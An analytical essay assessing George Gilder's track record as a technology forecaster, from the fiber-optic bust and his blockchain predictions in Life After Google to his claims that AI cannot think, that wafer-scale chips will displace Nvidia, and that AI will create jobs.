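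Gilder said he considered printing a sell warning every month. He had seen how his recommendations moved prices, and he feared that telling everyone to sell would be "a cataclysmic event". He also expected the half of his readers who had just bought in to be furious. His account is believable, but most subscribers, who were paying for his judgment, didn't get advice that he says he believed.

It's harder to believe that he knew a crash was coming, because he bought out his partners at the top of the market, kept his own money in Global Crossing, and was still promising a market without losers a year later. His losses also count against a more cynical explanation, that he talked up stocks so he could sell them. He had also turned down his partners' proposals for a hedge fund and a venture fund, which would have earned large fees, because of the conflicts of interest.

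### Why the companies failed

Schmidt's explanation, that abundance leads to price wars, fits the fiber companies well. Once a cable is in the ground, carrying more data over it costs very little, so an owner with spare capacity will accept almost any price. The technology Gilder admired destroyed the profits he expected from it, because every competitor could buy the same equipment to multiply what its cables carried. If capacity triples each year while traffic doubles, after three years there is more than three times as much capacity for each bit of traffic. Prices collapse, but the debts from building the network stay the same.

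Quiggin, an economist, made a related argument. He thought much of telecommunications was a natural monopoly, a business in which one network can serve everyone more cheaply than several can, because rivals that each build a full network duplicate one another's costs. He was writing about a collapse in the telecom sector in the same month that Gilder predicted "no loser".

Howard Anderson, founder of the research firm Yankee Group, put more weight on demand. He told Rivlin that business realities played "only a cameo role" in Gilder's theories, and summed up the thinking as "Build it and they will come". Wharton professor Gerald Faulhaber agreed that everyone had overestimated demand. He told Knowledge at Wharton that companies built fiber because they believed the internet was doubling every three months, and put it where building was cheap, such as under the North Atlantic, instead of where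 it would get traffic.

Gilder rejected this. He told Rivlin that the technology had worked and that the companies would have "survived and thrived" in a different financial climate. He blamed falling prices across the economy, which make debts harder to repay, and he blamed the Federal Reserve under Alan Greenspan for raising interest rates during the boom. He pointed out that MCI and McCaw Cellular had also grown by selling junk bonds, the high-interest debt of risky companies.

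He was right that debt made a bad market fatal, since a company without large interest payments could have waited for traffic to catch up. But the Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 6.5 to 1.75 percent during 2001, and Global Crossing still failed. Lenders had good reason to stop financing a company that had never made a profit. Anyone recommending shares in a heavily indebted company also has to consider whether it can keep borrowing.

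The telecom analyst Gary Arlen complained that Gilder left regulation out of his forecasts. That omission explains less about Global Crossing, whose main problem was a lack of customers. Yet in 2004 Gilder's own newsletter blamed the company's downfall on high taxes and "regulatory strangleholds." If that was true, Arlen was right that a telecom forecast had to account for regulation.

Crossing Wall Street's *Stocks and Ideologues* argues that Gilder also made the simpler mistake of investing in concepts and ignoring what a stock cost. A company can succeed and still be a bad investment if its shares were priced for greater success. Gilder came close to admitting this when he told Rivlin that he should have warned readers that JDS Uniphase, which made optical components, was not worth its share price.

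He also told Rivlin that the people who prosper are usually those who inherit the infrastructure that visionaries build. This has held up well. Level 3, another of the nine stars, survived and bought the reorganized Global Crossing in 2011, and cheap fiber helped the large internet companies grow. But investors who acted on that idea would have waited for the bankruptcies before buying any stock on his list.

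### Life After Google

In *Life After Google* (2018), Gilder expected blockchain to replace the centralized internet. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions kept by many computers, with no central owner. Each new batch of entries contains a code calculated from the previous batch, so altering an old entry breaks the chain, and the other computers reject the change.

According to the publisher's description on Goodreads, the new system would give the internet secure global payments and end Google's "aggregate-and-advertise" model of offering free services, gathering data on users and selling advertising. A "great unbundling" would spread computing power and commerce away from a few giant companies. The projects named in the description are bitcoin, ether, NEO and Hashgraph. In an August 2018 interview with the Hoover Institution, Gilder argued that cloud data centers were reaching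 their limits.

| Forecast | What happened | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Google's free, advertising-funded model ends | Alphabet, Google's parent, took in $137 billion in 2018 and $403 billion in 2025; advertising revenue grew about two and a half times | Wrong |
| Big data and machine learning fail to scale | Google became one of the leading developers of AI | Wrong |
| Computing moves out of central data centers | Alphabet's capital spending rose from $25 billion in 2018 to $91 billion in 2025, mostly for data centers and servers, and it planned to roughly double that in 2026 | Wrong |
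| Blockchain provides a global payments system | Stablecoins grew from about $3 billion in mid-2018 to about $300 billion at the end of 2025 | Partly right |
| Bitcoin and ether succeed | From July 2018 to the end of 2025, bitcoin rose about 12-fold and ether about sixfold | Right about price |
| NEO and Hashgraph succeed | NEO lost about nine-tenths of its value over the same period; Hashgraph's network opened in 2019 and remains small | Mostly wrong |

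Google's search business has faced a serious challenge since 2022, but from chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which rely even more heavily on big data and giant data centers. Advertising has fallen from about 85 percent of Alphabet's revenue to a little under three-quarters, largely because the company now sells more cloud computing.

Arnold Kling, who recommended the book in a review for Econlib, gave one reason why free services might last. Serving one more user costs an internet company almost nothing, so any charge drives away people who value the service at more than it costs to provide. Advertising has its own flaws, but it keeps the price at zero. Kling wrote that blockchain might make very small payments easier to collect, but he doubted that such payments would solve the problem.

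Bitcoin is the best evidence in Gilder's favor. It rose more than Alphabet's shares, which gained about fivefold over the same period, and large investment firms now sell funds that hold it. But most owners treat it as an investment and rarely spend it, so its price is a poor measure of whether it has become the payments system he described.

Stablecoins come closer to that system. These are digital tokens that an issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar, and people use them to send money across borders. But two companies, Tether and Circle, issue most of them, hold the reserves behind them and can freeze tokens. Blockchains are carrying payments, as Gilder expected, but they have not replaced central companies, as he wanted them to. Large organizations also govern the network of Hashgraph, an alternative to the usual blockchain design, through a council that Google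 joined in 2020.

Reviewers disagreed about the book from the start. In *Creationism on the Blockchain*, Gerard granted that Gilder knew technology but found the book's case for blockchain "rambling, ill-connected and unconvincing". The American Spectator's reviewer called Gilder prophetic, and disclosed that he worked for a blockchain trade association that had Gilder on its advisory board and that the two had been colleagues on and off for decades.

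The forecast about Google had no deadline, so a defender can always reply that Google's decline is still to come. The publisher wrote only that life after Google was "almost here". If "almost" meant five years, the forecast failed in 2023. Even with the extra five years Schmidt allowed Gilder, it would be due in 2028.

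## What has he predicted about AI, and does his record count for or against it?

*Life After Google* was partly about minds. In a 2018 interview with the Hoover Institution, Gilder said Google's founders believed in a future where machines outdo people and almost everyone lives on a guaranteed income, and he called that future "delusional". Two years later he expanded the argument in a short book, *Gaming AI: Why AI Can't Think but Can Transform Jobs*.

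He has made many more claims about AI since. In 2023 he gave an interview to Gain, a reporter for the technology site Silicon Republic. In 2024 he wrote a newsletter essay, *Life After NVIDIA*, about the company whose chips run most AI. In November 2025 he published a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed, *The Microchip Era Is About to End*, and gave a talk covered by Mind Matters, the Discovery Institute's news site on AI. He returned to the subject last summer in a book review, *Freedom and the Future* (2026).

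| Date | Claim | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI cannot think, because "the map is not the territory" (*Gaming AI*) | Philosophical | Nothing anyone could observe |
| 2020 | AI wins at games but fails where the world doesn't follow rules (*Gaming AI*) | Technical | Success at open-ended tasks |
| 2023 | ChatGPT is "a consensus engine" that projects past patterns forward (Gain) | Philosophical and technical | Original results, for the technical part |
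| 2023 | "The more technology, the more jobs" (Gain) | Economic | A lasting fall in employment as AI spreads |
| 2024 | Nvidia is near "a top", and its model will end "over the next decade" (*Life After NVIDIA*) | Technical | Continued growth, and GPU data centers still dominant in 2034 |
| 2025 | "Data centers in a box" will replace microchips (*The Microchip Era Is About to End*) | Technical | Nothing yet, because he gave no date |
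| 2025 | AI will make people "more productive and thus more employable" (Mind Matters) | Economic | A lasting fall in employment as AI spreads |
| 2026 | AI is blind to the "maelstrom of the actual world" (*Freedom and the Future*) | Technical | Success at open-ended tasks |

### Why he says machines cannot think

Gilder's target is an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. A machine that surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual task could also design better machines, Good argued, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". Mind Matters (2020) reprints the passage, which Gilder quotes in *Gaming AI*. InvestingByTheBooks' *Gilder, George*, a 2021 review by Mats Larsson, sets out most of Gilder's answer, and Mind Matters' *Why AI Geniuses Haven't Created True Thinking Machines* (2020) supplies the rest. It runs roughly as follows:

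1. A computer manipulates symbols according to rules.
2. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Gilder concludes that no logical system is complete in itself.
3. Alan Turing extended this result to computers. Gilder concludes that every computer needs a programmer outside it, and he identifies this programmer with what Turing called an "oracle".
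4. Claude Shannon measured information by surprise. A message with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so a message that was certain to arrive carries none. Gilder concludes that a deterministic machine can't produce anything new.
5. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce held that a symbol means something only to an interpreter. When a person sees a carton of eggs and thinks "12", there are the eggs, the number, and the person who connects them. A computer has the number but no interpreter.
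6. So machines cannot think, and whatever is creative in their output came from people.

Gödel's theorem is true, but step 2 helps Gilder only if human minds are free of the limits on machines, and Turing himself pointed out in 1950 that nobody had proved they are. We can tell that Gödel's unprovable statement is true only if we assume that the rules are consistent, and a computer can be given the same assumption. According to the podcast Multiverses, which covered a related argument by the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, accepting such reasoning means accepting that human minds run on mechanisms of which we are "wholly ignorant".

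If Larsson summarizes step 3 fairly, Gilder misreads Turing. The oracle in Turing's 1939 paper is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether any given program will ever stop. Human programmers can't answer that question for every program either.

Step 4 is based on a real theorem. Running data through a deterministic program cannot increase its entropy, Shannon's measure of average surprise. But entropy measures unpredictability, not originality. A record of a thousand fair coin tosses has a thousand bits of entropy but contains no ideas. A mathematical proof adds no information in Shannon's sense, because the theorem already followed from the axioms. If this argument rules out creative machines, it also rules out creative mathematicians. Language models also usually pick each word partly at random, so they aren't deterministic in ordinary use.

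Gilder has trouble keeping to this position. In the 2025 talk he said that "creativity is measured by surprise", then immediately said that AI would produce "all sorts of surprising outcomes". He could reply that the people using the AI deserve credit for the surprise, but he could say that whatever a machine did, because people built it, trained it and gave it the task. The same is true of his appeal to Peirce's interpreter, since on his account a machine that did everything a person does would still have nobody inside it who understands.

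So no observation could settle whether machines think, in his sense, or are conscious. He may be right about both, but neither claim predicts what machines will be able to do.

### Games and the open world

The testable part of *Gaming AI* is its claim about where AI works. Gilder wrote that AI assumes a world that is "determinist, capturable by big data, binary, ergodic, local, and orderly in time", according to Mind Matters' *Maps Are Not Territories and Reality Needn't Follow Our Rules* (2020). By "ergodic" he means that the same inputs always produce the same outputs, which is looser than the mathematical definition. The board game Go, which AI had mastered by 2016, fits this whole description, while a classroom or a hospital fits little of it. If Gilder is right, AI should continue to win at games but fail elsewhere.

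This was a respectable view in 2020. In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Aaronson recalled that as late as 2019 very few people in his field expected anything like today's language models to exist so soon, and that he didn't either.

In the book, Gilder wrote that AI's view of the world is "always of a rearview mirror", and he told Gain that its answers are "programmed from the past". This view has since become much harder to defend. In July 2025, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad sets new problems every year, so the systems had no published solutions to copy.

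A defender of Gilder could say that mathematics is still a game. Rao, in *the curiously playable universe*, suggests that humans spent a century turning mathematical wilderness into "exceptionally good game boards", where the legal moves are clear and a computer can check who has won. Much of programming is similar, because tests show whether the code runs. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The defender could use Rao's point to keep the idea that AI does best where success can be checked, but would have to accept that the closed world is far larger than a Go board and give up the claim that AI only repeats a consensus.

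Driving is a better test, since Mind Matters used it in 2020 to explain Gilder's argument. It said that a car that could drive anywhere would need a map that always matched the territory, so it expected progress only from cars that stay within fully mapped areas. Waymo's cars do stay within set areas. In May 2025 the company recalled their software after some of them had hit gates and chains across the road, which is the kind of failure Gilder's argument predicts. Even so, Waymo's own studies have found that its cars get into far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

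Gilder has not kept up with the evidence. In *Freedom and the Future* he relied on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet designed to test how well a system learns unfamiliar tasks. Gilder wrote that performance stayed "close to zero" from 2019 to 2024, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored around 5 percent. But in December 2024, a year and a half before Gilder's review came out, Chollet announced that another OpenAI model, o3, had scored 76 percent, or 88 percent with far more computing.

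### The end of the microchip

Gilder's forecasts about AI hardware most resemble the ones that made and then ruined his reputation. Chipmakers print the same circuit many times on a 12-inch disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cut it into chips. The printing machines can expose only about 800 square millimeters at a time, which limits the size of a chip. Large AI models therefore need thousands of chips, and moving data among them takes time and energy. Cerebras, a California company, leaves the wafer whole and connects its regions directly.

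In 2024 Gilder argued that wafer-scale computing would eventually make much of Nvidia's business obsolete. He was more careful about timing than he used to be. "No one believes that Cerebras will displace NVIDIA tomorrow," he wrote, and he expected the change to take years. But he also told investors that Nvidia was approaching "a pinnacle, which is another way of signifying a top". He put the company's value at nearly $3 trillion then, and at around $5 trillion in his op-ed the following year.

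In the op-ed, Gilder went further and announced "the end of chips", to be followed by data centers that fit in a box. His own numbers don't support this. The box he described holds 16 Cerebras wafers with 64 trillion transistors in all. Nvidia's latest chips have 208 billion transistors each, so the box equals about 300 of them. The largest data center he mentioned, xAI's Colossus 2, has an estimated one million chips, so replacing it would take more than 3,000 boxes. Transistor counts are a crude measure, and a wafer reduces communication between chips, but the boxes would also have to communicate with one another.

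UC Riverside's *Wafer scale computer chip* (2025) supports a milder version of the forecast. Ozkan, a researcher there, called wafer-scale processors "indispensable for training the most advanced AI models", but expected ordinary single-chip processors to remain because they are cheaper and more flexible. Downes, a Canadian researcher who commented on the op-ed, said wafer-scale technology had been in development for some time.

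Cerebras's business has done well, but its stock has done badly. The company went public in May 2026 at $185 a share, raised more than $5.5 billion and has contracts worth about $25 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras' May IPO Raised More Than $5.5 Billion at $185 a Share* (2026). By November 11, the shares were about 45 percent below the offering price and 74 percent below their first-day high, EconoTimes reported. Gilder expected Cerebras to help end Nvidia's era, but in December Cerebras announced a partnership with Nvidia. The shares jumped again but stayed below the offering price, according to a German finance site's *Cerebras-Aktie* (2026). Seven months is too short to judge the technology.

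### What he sells

Gilder still edits investment newsletters, including Gilder's Technology Report and Gilder's Moonshots, and his views on AI help sell them. *Life After NVIDIA* ends with a note about a "Big AI Lie", the idea that modern computers can think and reason like a human brain. Gilder warned that people who believed it could be holding expensive stocks "right before they crash", and offered details of a company trading under $10.

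On November 3, 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* published an op-ed in which Gilder praised multibeam lithography, a way of printing wafers without the usual size limit. The same day, in *The Wafer-Scale Breakthrough*, Gilder (2025) presented the technology to newsletter readers as the first step toward the wafer-scale age. He also told them about a small American chip factory, worth less than a billion dollars, that he thought could benefit if the government bought a stake. The author note beneath the op-ed mentioned his latest book but not the newsletters.

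In the newsletter, he also wrote that the wafer-scale breakthrough had proved "that matter can think in ways no classical machine can match". This is hard to reconcile with *Gaming AI* or the "Big AI Lie", and he seems to change his thesis about thinking machines when he has a stock to recommend. A financial interest doesn't make a forecast wrong, though, and Gilder lost heavily on his own advice in 2002, which suggests that he believes in what he sells.

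### Jobs

Gilder's economic argument is that employers hire people because they are productive, and technology makes people more productive and therefore more employable. He told Gain that jobs are not "a zero-sum game" and that the history of employment supports this. He also praised companies for doing more "with fewer and fewer people", and expected "more entrepreneurs and fewer workers". The two claims can both be true only if new companies create work faster than existing ones cut it.

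Mills (2026), in *Bill Gates Has a Spotty Vision About the Future*, makes a similar case against Gates, who expects far fewer jobs unless governments adopt the right policies. Mills cites the economist David Autor as showing that 60 percent of the job categories of about 1950 have since disappeared, without mass unemployment. But Autor and his colleagues found that about 60 percent of workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Their finding supports Mills's conclusion somewhat better than his version of it does, because it counts new work.

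Linehan (2026) makes the main objection in *The End of Work—and the New Arms Race*. Displaced workers found new jobs because they could always do something better or more cheaply than a machine. That may stop being true if AI substitutes for thought in general and robots substitute for hands. Gilder's answer has to be that machines cannot originate anything, so his forecast about jobs relies on his philosophy, though not on all of it. People could stay employed alongside very capable machines if customers preferred dealing with people, or if there were more work worth doing than machines could handle.

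*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, a 2025 study by the Budget Lab at Yale, found no discernible disruption to the American job market as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT came out. But *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of American payroll records by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen from the same year, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations.

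Gilder predicted that AI would create jobs. The job market has hardly changed in the three years after ChatGPT's release, which is weak evidence for his prediction, though it does show that anyone who predicted mass unemployment within that time was wrong.

Gilder may also have been wrong about which jobs would change. Kadykalo's (2021) review of *Gaming AI*, *Artificial Intelligence and Future of Human Jobs*, reports that Gilder expected AI to take on routine and mechanical work under human control. In 2023 he was looking forward to robots relieving people of manual labor. But Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found young workers losing ground in jobs that included software development and customer service. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, is optimistic, but more cautiously than Gilder. He thinks no laboratory breakthrough will suddenly put everyone out of work,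 but that future jobs will be radically different and people will need a lot of help adapting.

### Does the record transfer?

Gilder's admirers cite his past forecasts as a reason to trust him on AI. Porter Stansberry, who republished both newsletter essays for his own subscribers, introduced Gilder as a prophet who had foreseen the microchip, iPhones, Netflix and cryptocurrencies, in some cases with "an almost supernatural degree of accuracy", but left out the misses. A better version of this argument rests on fiber optics. In the early 1990s Gilder studied the engineering, disagreed with specialists at Bellcore about sending many colors of light down one fiber, and was right. He therefore deserves a hearing when he disagrees with specialists again.

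Research on forecasting gives reasons to doubt Gilder's AI predictions. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored more than 80,000 forecasts that 284 experts made over about two decades. Experts who explained everything with one big idea, whom he called hedgehogs, did worse than those who drew on many, and they did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialty. Gilder resembles a hedgehog. In 2024 he was still applying the rule he gave Kelly in 1993, to waste what is abundant and save what is scarce, and he uses Shannon's idea of surprise to explain computers, creativity and economic growth. But Tetlock's experts mostly forecast politics and economics, and they gave probabilities, which Gilder rarely does, so nobody can score him in the same way.

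For *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, had 34 volunteers grade 105 statements from a 1999 book by the technology forecaster Ray Kurzweil. They rated more than half of them plainly false. Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, from the same book, had split about evenly between right and wrong. Kurzweil is the leading proponent of the Singularity, a predicted moment when machines overtake human minds, and Gilder, a friend of his, wrote *Gaming AI* to argue against it. But both men extrapolate from the falling cost of computing, so these results are a reason to distrust long-range forecasts from either of them.

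Gilder has been wrong when predicting a technology's limits as well as when expecting too much of one. He said in 1993 that the phone companies' electronic switches would be almost worthless within ten years, and in 2018 that big data and machine learning would fail to scale. Both forecasts failed. These are only two cases, but the second is about AI itself. His defenders could answer that his worst errors came from expecting too much of a technology, whereas on AI he is setting limits. This is a fair point about bandwidth and blockchain, but the two failed forecasts weaken it.

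His hardware forecast has a longer history. In each of *Life After Television*, *Life After Google* and *Life After NVIDIA*, he argued that a dominant, centralized business was about to give way to something better. Broadcasting did shrink, but about two decades later than he predicted, and Google and Nvidia have kept growing. Few of his technology forecasts concerned employment, so they provide almost no basis for judging his predictions about jobs.

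Another reply is that an argument should be judged on its merits, whoever makes it. Larsson's review treats *Gaming AI* this way. He hopes that Gilder is right, says that the main question is whether he is, and never mentions the telecom crash. This approach is right for the argument from Gödel and Shannon, because a reader can check each step. It works less well for a claim that one kind of processor will take over the industry, because few readers can judge the engineering, and fewer still can judge the costs and customers that Gilder has often left out.
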